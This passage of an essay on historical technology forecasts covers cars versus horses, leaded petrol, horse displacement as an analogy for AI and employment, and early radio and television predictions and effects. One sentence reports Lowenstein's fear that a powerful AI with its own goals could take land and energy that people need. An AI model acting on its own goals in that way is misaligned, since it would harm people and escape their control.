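The choice of years matters more than the arithmetic. The 1867 figure, four deaths a week, comes from the Revs Institute, and the 1929 and 1990 figures come from the city's traffic records.

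| Year | Cause | Deaths in New York | Deaths per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | Horse traffic | about 210 | about 24 |
| 1900 | Horse traffic | 200 | 5.8 |
| 1929 | Motor traffic | about 1,300 | about 19 |
| 1990 | Motor traffic | 701 | 9.6 |
| 2003 | Motor traffic | 344 | 4.3 |

Cars in 1929 were more than three times as deadly per resident as horses in 1900, and in 1990 they were still considerably deadlier. If the comparison used horses in 1867 instead, horses would look deadlier than cars in any year, but the 1867 estimate is old and covers only Manhattan.

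Morris also compares deaths per vehicle, but his comparison is between horses and modern cars. In Chicago in 1916 there were 16.9 horse-related deaths for every 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles, nearly seven times the city's rate for cars in 1997. Across the United States in 1916, there were more than 20 deaths for every 10,000 motor vehicles, so a car was probably at least as dangerous as a wagon at the time. Cars became safer over decades as brakes, roads, licensing and medical care improved, and American deaths per mile driven fell by more than 90% between 1921 and 2003.

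### Lead and carbon dioxide

No one in 1900 could have predicted leaded petrol, because General Motors researchers discovered only in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. People did foresee the harm once the product existed. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1923 and 1924, and in 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the wider public would be poisoned so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before they noticed. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of nearly three points.

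The science needed to foresee the effect of carbon dioxide already existed. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He was thinking of coal, expected the change to take many centuries and later wrote that a warmer climate would be pleasant. To connect his result with cars, a forecaster would have had to expect petrol cars to prevail over electric ones and imagine more than a billion vehicles. Road transport now produces about a sixth of the carbon dioxide from the world's energy use.

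Morris concedes that cars may do more total environmental damage than urban horses did, but argues that they do less per vehicle and per mile. This is plausible for local pollution. But climate change depends on the total, which grew because cars were so much more useful than horses.

### Which kinds of forecast came true

The table is a selection and can't give a success rate, because later writers have preserved forecasts that were strikingly right or strikingly wrong.

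| Level | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Motors will replace horses in large cities (Edison, 1895) | Right, but too early |
| Adoption | The motor cab is a fad (Trevelyan, 1897) | Wrong |
| Adoption | Electric cars will displace all others (Republican News Item, 1899) | Wrong throughout the twentieth century |
| Use | Motor vehicles will haul heavy goods (Sennett, 1896) | Right |
| Use | They cannot compete with trains over long distances (Ingersoll, 1899) | Wrong |
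| Use | Every man will own a car (Republican News Item, 1899) | Nearly right in the United States |
| Consequence | Streets will be cleaner (Republican News Item, 1899) | Right about manure, but exhaust replaced it |
| Consequence | Travel will be less dangerous (Edison, 1895) | Wrong for many decades |
| Consequence | Cities will spread far into the countryside (Wells, 1901) | Right, though less far |
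| Consequence | Traffic will flow twice as well (The Car, 1902) | Wrong |

The forecasters who predicted the car's consequences badly usually imagined the streets of 1900 with a car in place of each horse. Wells did better because he asked how people would change their behaviour once they could travel faster. But he reasoned only from travel time, so he could predict where people would live but not the air pollution from cars.

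## The fall in horse numbers as a warning for human workers

Edison correctly predicted in 1895 that machines would replace horses, but earlier predictions of this kind had been wrong. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, notes that canals, railways and even bicycles each led some people to expect the end of the horse. Instead, new technology created more work for horses for most of the nineteenth century, before they lost nearly all their work in about forty years. Pessimists about AI fear the same reversal for human workers.

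### How canals and railways created work for horses

Demand for horses held up after England built its canals, even though a horse towing a boat can move about fifty times as much as a horse pulling a cart. Canals made transport cheaper, so people sent far more goods.

Railways competed with horses more directly. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway opened between the two cities that September, and by 1833 only one coach was left. But while railways replaced horses on long journeys, they increased demand for them on short ones, because passengers and goods still had to reach the stations, as they did in the American cities Morris studied. The number of horses working in English transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

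American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 21.6 million in 1900, according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. Over those sixty years of railway building, their number grew slightly faster than the human population.

Coal had a similar boom. Better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, which made so many new uses worthwhile that total coal consumption rose. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, the economist Brad DeLong discusses a question the journalist Annie Lowrey put to workers in March 2026: are they coal or horses? DeLong expects software engineers and others who can use AI to complement their work to resemble coal for some time, but thinks machines could eventually displace people from any set of tasks, as they displaced horses.

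### How fast the horses disappeared

Trucks could make both long and short journeys, so they left no hauling work for horses. Farm work took longer to mechanise. The first petrol tractors were enormous, and *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) explains that farmers could plough with them but not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 was the first tractor that could do both. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors better at hauling, and within six years 95% of new American tractors had them. In 1940, four fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules.

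The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's tractor figures with census counts of animals on farms, including those in USDA's *Horses and Mules*. Tractors' share of pulling power in the last row is for 1960.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23% | 65% |
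| 1950 | 7.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 72% | 97% |

Writers on AI give conflicting figures for this decline. The most widely read account, Andy Jones's short talk *Horses*, published in December 2025, puts the fall at 90% between 1930 and 1950. An economist who blogs as tim h puts it at 70% from the peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

Jones's version is wrong, because the census figures show a fall of about 60% between 1930 and 1950. Olmstead and Rhode put the peak at 26.7 million in 1918 and the number in 1960 at under 3 million. Measured from that peak, the fall was just over 70% by 1950 and nearly 90% by 1960. Jones has roughly the right total, but the fall took about four decades rather than two. The mistake may have come from accounts such as Longreads (2015), which also gives a fall of 90% by the 1950s but measures it from the arrival of tractors early in the century.

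Jones's figure does fit the horses that worked in cities and mines. The number of horses off the farm fell 89%, from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

The decline on farms began slowly and sped up. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports falls of 44% from 1920 to 1940, 46% from 1940 to 1950 and 57% from 1950 to 1958, or about 3%, 6% and 10% a year.

At first, farmers reduced their herds mainly by breeding fewer horses. Between 1920 and 1930 the number of yearling horses on farms fell by 63%, while the total number of horses fell by only 32%. Slaughter became common later. Federally inspected plants killed about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 and almost half in 1956, mostly for pet food. The popular story of plough horses ending up as dog food fits the 1950s better than the 1920s.

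### Leontief's forecast

The economist Wassily Leontief made the best-known comparison between horses and workers. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used horses to criticise output per worker, the usual measure of productivity. If a farm's harvest stays the same while tractors replace its horses, the harvest per horse keeps rising until the last horse leaves, even though the horses have not become more valuable. Output per worker can likewise grow while employers need workers less and less.

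Leontief made the argument more fully in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He argued that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced muscle but still needed people to control them, so mental skills became more valuable and wages rose. Computers were now taking over mental work too. He thought a machine could in principle replace any worker who followed specific instructions, and that displaced workers were no more certain to find other work than horses had been.

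Lower wages would only delay this, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor. Wages could not fall far before people were unable to live on them, and machines could keep improving even after that point. Leontief expected growing demand for services to protect employment for a while. But once services made up most of the economy, that growth would slow and automation would outweigh it.

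He did not think people had to share the fate of horses, because people can vote. He proposed shorter working hours, with government payments to make up for the lost wages. The average work week in American factories had already fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to about 42 in the mid-1940s, but it had then stopped falling.

The forecast seemed to be coming true in 1982, when Leontief wrote in Scientific American that unemployment was higher after each turn of the business cycle. The American rate was above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983. It then fell, and in *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2016) the economist Timothy Taylor lists four later periods when it was 5.5% or lower. The rate jumped to almost 15% early in the 2020 pandemic, but was below 4% again by early 2022.

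Part of the explanation is that Leontief extrapolated from the 1970s, an unusually turbulent decade. Taylor adds that Leontief wrote very little about new products and industries. If Americans had been content with the goods of 1982, they could have worked far fewer hours as machines improved, but they wanted better medical care, housing and information technology, and employers hired people to provide them. Computers at the time could also do only what a programmer could spell out step by step, and most jobs include tasks that nobody knew how to describe that way. This limit matters much less now, because language models learn from examples.

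Leontief was more accurate about inequality. Taylor agrees that incomes became more unequal and that opportunities for less skilled workers shrank. The rise in unemployment that Leontief described stopped soon after he wrote. But he set no date for the end of the process, so four decades without mass unemployment don't show that it can never happen.

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

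Economists who reject the comparison with horses often cite comparative advantage. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, call it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have a comparative advantage in every activity. They are logically right. Even if a machine were better than people at every task, its lead would be larger in some tasks than in others, and people would have a comparative advantage where it was smallest. They conclude from this that "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform".

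Horses had a comparative advantage too. In an example by tim h, in one day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, and the horse gives up 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

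Suppose a farmer with one horse and one tractor has three acres to plough each day and can sell any spare hauling.

| | Without the horse | With the horse |
|---|---|---|
| Acres the horse ploughs | 0 | 1 |
| Acres the tractor ploughs | 3 | 2 |
| Share of the day left for hauling | 40% | 60% |
| Ton-miles the tractor hauls | 20 | 30 |

Keeping the horse lets the farmer haul 10 extra ton-miles a day. If hauling sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, the extra hauling brings in $1 a day, and the farmer should keep the horse if its upkeep is 80 cents. If the price of hauling falls to 6 cents, the extra hauling brings in only 60 cents and the farmer should get rid of the horse, although its comparative advantage in ploughing hasn't changed. A worker is worth keeping only if its output is worth more than its upkeep, and comparative advantage cannot guarantee that.

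The price of hauling falls because tractors get cheaper. The farmer could replace the horse by hiring a second tractor for a fifth of a day to plough the same acre. This costs $1 if a tractor is $5 a day, and 60 cents if it is $3. The horse's work can never be worth more than the cost of the cheapest machine that does the same job. Comparative advantage helps an owner divide work among the horses and tractors already on the farm, but it doesn't settle whether to buy another tractor and sell the horse.

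The price of hay also halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because fewer horses were eating it, and this probably kept some horses in work for longer. But horses still needed stables, vets and daily attention. American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal. Unlike a tractor, which burns fuel only when it is running, a horse has to eat even when it is idle. By 1956, Csorba found, two thirds of the farms that used horses or mules for work did so on fewer than ten days a year.

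A person's cost of living is the equivalent of a horse's upkeep. If AI could do everything a person can do for less than that person needs for food and housing, no employer would have a reason to pay that person a living wage. AI would also make many goods cheaper, as tractors lowered the price of hay, but rents might not fall as fast as wages. People who couldn't earn enough would have to live on savings, family support or public benefits.

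Lowenstein takes the comparison further and argues that AI could lead to human extinction. American horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres in 1915 and from only 5 million in 1960, because farmers had better uses for the land. Many people were fond of horses, but not enough to give up that much land. Lowenstein fears that a very powerful AI with its own goals would have the same reason to take resources that people need. For that to happen, AI itself would have to control the land and energy, which goes well beyond replacing workers.

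### Jones on steady progress and sudden replacement

Jones's main point is that engines improved steadily for a long time before they replaced horses. According to the talk, they improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and for the first 120 years horses "didn't notice at all". Then engines became good enough and the horses disappeared. That rate is plausible, since it would make engines about 38 times better over 200 years, and DeLong says the efficiency of steam engines rose 40-fold, from 0.5% around 1750 to 20% by 1900. But the farm horse was replaced by a different engine, light enough to drive across a field, rather than by a more efficient steam engine. The change also took decades of work on tyres, hitches and air filters.

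Even when a machine improves steadily, replacement can be sudden or gradual, depending on how fast the machine improves and how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a machine must be twice as good to take over the hardest task as to take over the easiest. If it improves by 20% a decade, getting from the easiest task to the hardest takes 38 years. If it doubles in ability every year, it takes one year.

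Jones also uses the example of chess, where computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale. According to the talk, a human grandmaster won 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and lost 90% ten years later. These figures are not quite consistent, because a player who scores 90% is rated about 380 points above the opponent, so the reversal requires a change of about 760 points, or 15 years at that rate. The best computers were also ahead of Jones's dates, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The general point still holds, because a steady gain in rating quickly changes who wins once the two sides are close.

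The third example comes from Jones's own job at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In 2024 Jones and other experienced staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Claude began answering some of them that December, and six months later Jones was getting 80% fewer questions. By then Claude was answering about 30,000 a month, at roughly a thousandth of the cost.

Demand for answers grew more than sevenfold when they became cheap, just as demand for coal did. But Claude met the extra demand, and the human experts had less of this work than before. This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on the Jevons paradox, because growing demand protects workers only if people still do some of the additional work. But answering questions was only part of Jones's job, so the example shows how quickly a task can disappear, not how quickly a whole occupation can.

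### How people differ from horses

The tractor replaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had cut the labour American farms needed by the equivalent of about 1.7 million workers, more than a quarter of the decline in farm employment since 1910. Unlike the horses, many former farm workers and their children found other work in factories, shops and offices.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives several reasons to expect people to keep adapting. The most technical is that AI and people are imperfect substitutes. Perfect substitutes can always replace each other at the same rate, so an AI that could do the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even university graduates and other workers are not perfect substitutes for each other. Their elasticity of substitution, which measures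 how easily employers can swap one group for the other, is just under 2, while for perfect substitutes it is infinite.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let H be the amount of human work and A the amount of AI work, and suppose total output is

(√H + √A)²,

which has an elasticity of 2. Each kind of work earns what one more unit of it would add to output. With one unit of each, output is 4 and people earn 2. If AI work grows to 100 units, output rises to 121 and people earn 11. Their income is more than five times higher, although their share of the total has dropped from a half to a eleventh. If AI were a perfect substitute, output would be H + A and people would earn 1 however much AI there was. They would earn less still if land or equipment became scarce.

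Tabarrok's claim that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything was not true for most of the transition. Early tractors were good at ploughing but useless for weeding, so many farmers kept both tractors and horses. Tractors became close substitutes for horses only after decades of improvement. An elasticity measured between two groups of people is therefore a poor guide to AI, because AI's weaknesses may disappear, as tractors' inability to weed did with the Farmall.

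Tabarrok's second reason is that people can use new tools, while horses "can't drive a tractor". Farmers still earn a good living although food is cheap, because machines let each of them produce much more. This is a real difference, but horses also became more productive with canals and better equipment. Companies bought that equipment because a horse was still the best thing to attach to it. They will buy tools for human workers only as long as a person with the tool is a better investment than an AI working alone.

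The third reason is that people will own the AI systems and receive the income from them, and Tabarrok expects them to spend much of it on things that other people make or do. As automated goods become very cheap, a growing share of spending tends to go to whatever is still hard to automate, such as health care and restaurant service. Some customers will also pay extra for handmade goods. Horses owned nothing, and farmers who made money from tractors did not spend it on horse labour.

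Leontief used a similar argument about a family farm in Iowa. The family worked far fewer hours than fifty years earlier and might have earned less in wages, but it was much richer because it owned the machines. Taylor objects that most of the family's neighbours had left farming. The workers in Leontief's example were also the owners, whereas most workers today own little of the AI industry. The wages a rich owner pays to a few musicians and cooks do not make up for those lost by thousands of office workers.

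Tabarrok admits that the argument is "not a mathematical deduction" and could fail if robots with human-like intelligence took most jobs without making the economy much richer, or if people spent most of their income on virtual goods that only AI can produce. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, also thinks the horse comparison hides several separate steps. He argues that horses had basically one job, and that many more things would have to go wrong before people became obsolete. In *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a 2015 reply to Mokyr and his co-authors published by Equitable Growth, DeLong was less confident and shared Leontief's concern that computers were starting to replace brains as well as muscle.

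The pessimists have to assume that AI will learn new kinds of work, including physical work, at least as quickly as people can, that it will do this work for less than a person needs to live on, and that voters will not intervene. The optimists have to assume that AI will remain much weaker at some tasks than at others, and that customer demand for those weaker tasks will be enough to employ most people at good wages. Neither of the optimists' assumptions is necessary if ownership or taxes spread the income from AI widely, but people would then live well without needing their jobs, which is closer to what Leontief proposed than to what Mokyr and his co-authors expected.

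### Employment so far

In 2026 DeLong wrote that demand for programmers had kept rising so far, because each new set of tools made software cheaper and widened the range of things worth building. This is what optimists would expect, but DeLong gave no employment figures and doubted the rise could continue forever.

Steady employment across the whole economy would not be strong evidence against the pessimists either. The total number of horses and mules in the United States, on and off farms, barely changed between 1910 (about 27.5 million) and 1920 (about 27.4 million), even though the number off farms had already fallen by 38%. Falling pay in many unrelated occupations at once would be a clearer warning, especially if people who lost those jobs could not find others that paid as well.

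## What people expected of radio and television

In 1900 anyone could see what a motor car was for, because horses already did the same work. The nearest thing to radio was the telegraph, and for about twenty years most of radio's developers treated it as a telegraph without wires. They were right that it would work, but they didn't foresee that its most important use would be broadcasting.

### From private messages to broadcasting

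Guglielmo Marconi and his rivals sold wireless as a way to send messages where nobody could lay a cable. Ships' crews were the first to benefit, according to The History of the Twentieth Century's *The Radio Music Box* (2021). When the American inventor Lee de Forest described his new transmitter to financiers in 1909, he judged it as a telegrapher would, by how many words it could send. The New York Times' *De Forest Tells of a New Wireless* (1909) reported a rate of 40,000 words an hour.

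Anyone with a receiver could listen to a radio signal, which was a serious defect for private messages. Marconi claimed that careful tuning solved the problem. In June 1903 the magician Nevil Maskelyne embarrassed him by transmitting rude verses to the receiver at a London lecture on Marconi's system. Few people in the business saw that a signal everyone could hear might be worth more than a private one, although a Budapest company had been sending news and concerts to telephone subscribers since 1893.

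De Forest was an exception. He broadcast opera from New York in 1910, and in the autumn of 1916 he began daily broadcasts from a station in the Bronx. According to a biography quoted by Early Radio History, his listeners were mostly hobbyists with their own wireless sets. They gave broadcasters an audience before any company sold radios for the living room.

The US Navy closed the amateurs' stations in 1917, during the First World War. After the war Frank Conrad, an engineer at the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, began playing records over the air from his garage near Pittsburgh. In September 1920 a local department store advertised radio sets to people who wanted to hear him. A Westinghouse vice president, Harry Davis, saw the advertisement and realised that the company could sell sets to the general public if it gave people something to listen to. Westinghouse opened its station,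 KDKA, on 2 November 1920 by broadcasting the results of the presidential election.

Manufacturers paid for the first programmes to sell radio sets. Few people wanted advertisers to pay for them instead. In 1922 Herbert Hoover, then the commerce secretary, called it inconceivable that the country would let radio drown in "advertising chatter". That August a New York station owned by the telephone company AT&T sold ten minutes of airtime to a property company for $50, and within a decade advertisers were paying for most popular programmes. De Forest still disliked this in 1932 and suggested a tax on radio sets instead, according to *An American Comment*.

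### Sarnoff's "radio music box"

David Sarnoff, who later ran the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), is often credited with foreseeing all this as a young manager at Marconi's American company. In a memo, he proposed a "Radio Music Box" that would make radio a "household utility" like the piano or phonograph. Families within 25 to 50 miles of a transmitter would hear music, lectures and baseball scores, and farmers could listen to concerts in the nearest city. If a million of the country's 15 million families bought a set at $75, the company would take in $75 million.

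Sarnoff said he wrote the memo in 1915, and Hagley's *Who Was David Sarnoff?* still gives that date, but a 1938 history of radio printed the text as a memo from 1916. Haskins's *Radio Music Box Memo* reports that the historian Louise Benjamin searched the archives and found no detailed version from either year. She did find a short note of 8 November 1916 in which Sarnoff told his boss, Edward Nally, that his faith in "my music box scheme" was even stronger than before. The detailed proposal first appears in a 28-page report from January 1920. A researcher who searched the company's files on Sarnoff's behalf in 1925 couldn't find a 1915 letter either.

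Sarnoff probably had the basic idea by 1916 and worked out the details later. Even the 1920 version was a real forecast, because it came nine months before KDKA opened. But de Forest was already broadcasting in Sarnoff's city when Sarnoff wrote the 1916 note. Sarnoff's achievement was to see that ordinary families would want what the amateurs had.

The memo was less accurate about sales and funding. Pierri calls its sales estimates "wildly low". Sarnoff had imagined 7% of families buying a set, and about 40% had one by 1930, though RCA's radio sales in the first three years, $83.5 million, were close to his figure. He also expected sales of sets to pay for the programmes. That could work only while sales were growing, because a family buys a radio once but wants new programmes every night. An RCA committee later looked for a way to pay for broadcasting without advertising and reported that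 there was none.

Both men also expected radio to improve public taste. In the interview *The Future of Broadcasting and Television* (1928), de Forest predicted that within five years Americans would find most "cheap jazz" distasteful. Seven years later, radio was helping to make swing the most popular music in the country. In 1939, Sarnoff made a similar prediction about television drama.

### How long television would take

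People were enthusiastic about television before radio broadcasting existed. A writer for The Spectator (1926), who saw a friend's face on John Logie Baird's six-inch screen in London, recalled that people in 1880 had confidently predicted seeing by telegraph.

The television of the 1920s used a spinning disc. In the receiver that Time's *Practical Television* described in 1928, the disc had 48 holes arranged in a spiral and turned 18 times a second in front of a flickering neon lamp. Each hole drew one line, and each turn produced one rough picture. The disc had to stay exactly in step with the one at the transmitter, and the viewer had to keep adjusting a knob to stop the picture from distorting.

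Lists of failed predictions often quote de Forest as calling television "commercially and financially" an impossibility. *Clock Quotes* (Coturnix, 2008) gives the full sentence without a date or source, and other lists usually date it to 1926. The wording is doubtful, but he said similar things in 1928. He told *Time* that television would never be practical in the home as long as it needed large rotating parts. He also told *Radio Broadcast* (1928) that reasonably priced sets would not be on sale within five years, "and very likely not within twenty-five".

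De Forest was right about the rotating parts, since later sets had no disc and instead swept a beam of electrons across the screen. But he thought eliminating the disc would take a discovery as radical as the X-ray, even though the young inventor Philo Farnsworth had already transmitted a simple image electronically in September 1927.

Sarnoff told Time that television would be "an art and an industry" in five years. Manufacturers first sold sets in 1938, but few families could afford them, and the Second World War then stopped production. Affordable sets became common only around 1950, so de Forest's forecast was a few years too pessimistic and Sarnoff's was well over a decade too optimistic.

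Some sceptics in the industry doubted only television's timing. In April 1939 Eugene McDonald, president of the radio manufacturer Zenith, wrote to 60,000 dealers that "Zenith is ready-but television is not", because the government had not yet set technical standards. It approved them two years later. Old TV History's *April 1939* (2025) reprints McDonald's notice.

### Not enough time, and the plywood box

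The New York Times supposedly wrote in 1939 that people would have to keep their eyes glued to a screen and that "the average American family hasn't time for it". The likely author is Orrin Dunlap, the newspaper's radio editor, who was not hostile to television. For his book *The Outlook for Television* (1932), he had asked a bishop, a polar explorer and de Forest how it might affect their fields. The New York Daily News, among others, made the same argument at the time in *When Television Comes*, though it expected television to have a greater influence on daily life some day.

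Dunlap's argument was reasonable for people who listened to the radio while they cooked or sewed, but it assumed that families would not give up other activities to watch television. By 1950, households with a television were watching more than four and a half hours a day, according to Gentzkow's *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006).

Old TV History (2023) reprints an October 1939 column, signed with Dunlap's initials, that contains a better prediction. A stage performer could repeat an act every night because the audience changed, but a broadcast reached everyone at once, so the performer would need new material for the next broadcast.

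The film producer Darryl Zanuck is famous for saying in 1946 that people would soon tire of staring at a plywood box every night. Futility Closet's *Box Scores* (2013) repeats the line, but Fisher's *Quotes Z* marks it "source unknown" and words it differently. The line is also misleading about Hollywood. Paramount invested in the television company DuMont as early as 1938, according to Fryers's *Television wasn’t the death knell for cinema* (2025). *Television and Hollywood in the 1940s* reports that studios also hoped to show broadcasts to paying audiences in cinemas, but that business stayed small.

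Better-documented remarks from Hollywood were more cautious. Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin (1939) quoted the director Cecil B. DeMille as saying that television would no more kill films than radio had. Film Bulletin (1952) quoted a speech in which the studio head Jack Warner said that competitors "make inroads for a short spell". Cinema survived, but Warner badly underestimated the damage, as American attendance roughly halved in the decade after 1946.

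Some of the best forecasts of how people would use television are in the American Historical Association's *What Is the Future of Television?* (1945), a discussion pamphlet for American soldiers. It predicted that families would arrange their furniture around the screen, that advertisers would pay for most programmes and that people would watch far more entertainment than education. It looked at what people already chose on the radio, where more than 70% of evening programmes had no educational purpose, and suggested that the hope of a "utopia by the fireside" might be "a lot of hot air". It also quoted a former radio regulator who wrongly expected family cars to stand idle while everyone watched television.

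### Vaudeville in front of a camera

NBC, RCA's broadcasting company, began regular television in New York on 30 April 1939. Sarnoff had just called television a "torch of hope in a troubled world". The first weekly schedule had two hours of studio programmes, at least one outdoor broadcast and 23 hours set aside for short films. In one week that September, viewers could watch the operetta *H.M.S. Pinafore*, a recent stage play and a 1935 Sherlock Holmes film, according to Television Obscurities. A Los Angeles station broadcast plays, lectures and vaudeville acts. It also sent pictures of fingerprints to police 30 miles away, a use much closer to telegraphy.

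Milton Berle, who had performed in vaudeville since childhood, began hosting NBC's *Texaco Star Theater* in June 1948. The programme televised a vaudeville bill of sketches, singers and acrobats, and soon became the most popular show on American television. The trade press called such programmes "vaudeo", a blend of "vaudeville" and "video".

Television took situation comedies, quiz shows and soap operas from radio. *I Love Lucy*, which began in 1951, grew out of a radio comedy with the same star. Formats that depended more on television took longer to appear. Broadcasters first used instant replay in sport in 1963, and the first 24-hour news channel opened in 1980.

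A few people had recognised television's particular strengths much earlier. Illuminations' *OTD in early British television* quotes a British discussion from February 1939 in which the writer noted that each roomful of viewers was an audience in itself, and that an actor who looked into the camera seemed to be looking directly at the viewer. Newsreaders and talk-show hosts later relied on this effect.

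### McLuhan's claim and its use for AI

The media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote in *Understanding Media* (1964) that "the 'content' of any medium is always another medium". Writing contains speech, and print contains writing. He made one exception for the electric light, which he thought had no content unless someone used it to spell out words. People now usually repeat a different version of the claim, that a new medium carries old content at first and develops its own forms later.

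Radio and television fit this version fairly well, but early film is a partial counterexample. In *Spectacle, weirdness, and novelty*, Leotta describes what the film scholar Tom Gunning called the "cinema of attractions". Until about 1908, many films had no story and just showed something striking, such as a train arriving at a station. Films based on plays and novels then became dominant, so in this respect cinema moved towards older content. The counterexample is only partial because some of the earliest films, including Thomas Edison's film of boxing cats, recorded existing stage acts.

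The NEXT Conference's *AI as new media* applied the popular version to AI in 2024. It argued that people first use generative AI to make familiar text, images and code faster, and that its real impact will come from things nobody could make before. Its examples include a Barcelona project that creates images from people's descriptions of their memories. Researchers were testing the project with dementia patients.

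Leotta reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from the opposite pattern. He compared "AI slop", the bizarre short videos that fill social media, with the cinema of attractions, and suggested that AI video might develop into a serious art form, as early film did.

These comparisons are a good reason not to judge AI only by its present uses. They are much weaker evidence that important new forms will appear, because people remember the media that developed them and forget those that didn't, such as television in cinemas. They also don't show what the new forms would be. Someone who knew in 1948 that vaudeo would not last could not have predicted instant replay from that.

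### Television and voter turnout

Fortune's *TV's time of trouble* (1951) said that people had prophesied "many and terrible" things about television. Others had high hopes, especially for democracy. Sig Mickelson, a senior executive at the broadcaster CBS, wrote in 1960 of an "infinite broadening of the democratic process". Yet American voter turnout fell sharply over the next fifteen years.

Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show that television was the cause. Gentzkow, an American economist, used a natural experiment, in which a real event reaches some places before others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Some American cities had television more than ten years before others, partly because the government banned new stations during the war and froze new licences from 1948 to 1952.

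Large, rich cities still tended to get television first, and turnout there might have fallen anyway. But a city's signal also reached the countryside around it. Newton County, Indiana, had only 27 people per square mile but received television early because it was near Chicago. Gentzkow could compare counties like this with similar rural counties that got television later.

He used data on about 3,000 counties from 1940 to 1972. In simplified form, his model is

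turnout = county effect + region-and-year effect + b × years of television + other factors.

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the region-and-year effect accounts for changes that affected a whole region at once. The remaining term, b, is the change in turnout for each year a county had television. Gentzkow estimated it at about −0.2 percentage points in midterm congressional elections. In presidential years it was about −0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

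The estimated total effect depends on whether the model allows television's influence to differ between counties and fade over time. The table shows the estimated loss of turnout outside the South by 1970.

| Model | Midterm elections | Presidential elections |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect everywhere, no fading | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Effect differs between counties and can fade (preferred) | 5.6 points | 3.1 points |
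| Effect differs between counties, no fading | 9.5 points | 6.2 points |

In Gentzkow's preferred model, television explains about half the decline in midterm turnout since the 1950s and a quarter of the decline in presidential years. The direction of the midterm effect is more certain than its size, because turnout fell faster where television had arrived earlier in nearly every group of similar counties he compared.

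The likely explanation is that people gave up better sources of political news. The national evening news lasted only fifteen minutes until 1963, and in the early 1950s network radio had about seven times as much scheduled news as network television. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates for Congress. This also explains why the effect was larger in midterms, since television carried little news about local races.

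Radio seems to have had the opposite effect. The economist David Strömberg found that it raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s, perhaps because people could listen to it and still read a newspaper. Television's effect also depended on its programmes. Oberholzer and Waldfogel found that Hispanic turnout rose in places that gained local Spanish-language television news. To predict television's effect on turnout, a forecaster in 1940 would have needed to know what people would watch and what they would stop reading, as well as how many would own a television.

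### Television and children's test scores

Parents and teachers worried about television's effect on children almost as soon as it appeared. Television clearly changed how children spent their time. A study of 622 Boston children in 1950 and 1951 found that those with television spent about an hour and a half more each day on all media combined. They also went to bed almost half an hour later and spent less time on homework and active play.

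Later studies often found that children who watched more television did worse at school, but those children also tended to come from poorer families. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, avoided this problem by again using the fact that television reached cities in different years. If a city got its first station in 1954, a child born there in 1948 had almost no television before starting school, while one born in 1954 grew up with it. An earlier version of the study, *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (2006), compared such children within the same area, using 1965 test scores from more than 300,000 pupils.

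An extra year of television before school raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to just under the 51st, and the true effect could easily be zero. The gains were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home or whose mothers had not finished high school. Television may have exposed these children to more English. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found no sign that early television reduced later earnings or years of schooling, though those estimates were less precise.

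The study rules out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations for each year of exposure. Over five preschool years, that allows a loss of up to 0.15, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 44th percentile. The results also depend on the programmes of the early 1950s and what children would otherwise have been doing, so they are weak evidence about today's children and their phones.

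## What film, radio and television did to stage performers

Vaudeville lost most of its audience to film in the 1920s, when television was still an experiment, and then lost much of the rest to radio and the Depression. Milton Berle's television show revived it in 1948, more than fifteen years after it had collapsed.

### The end of vaudeville

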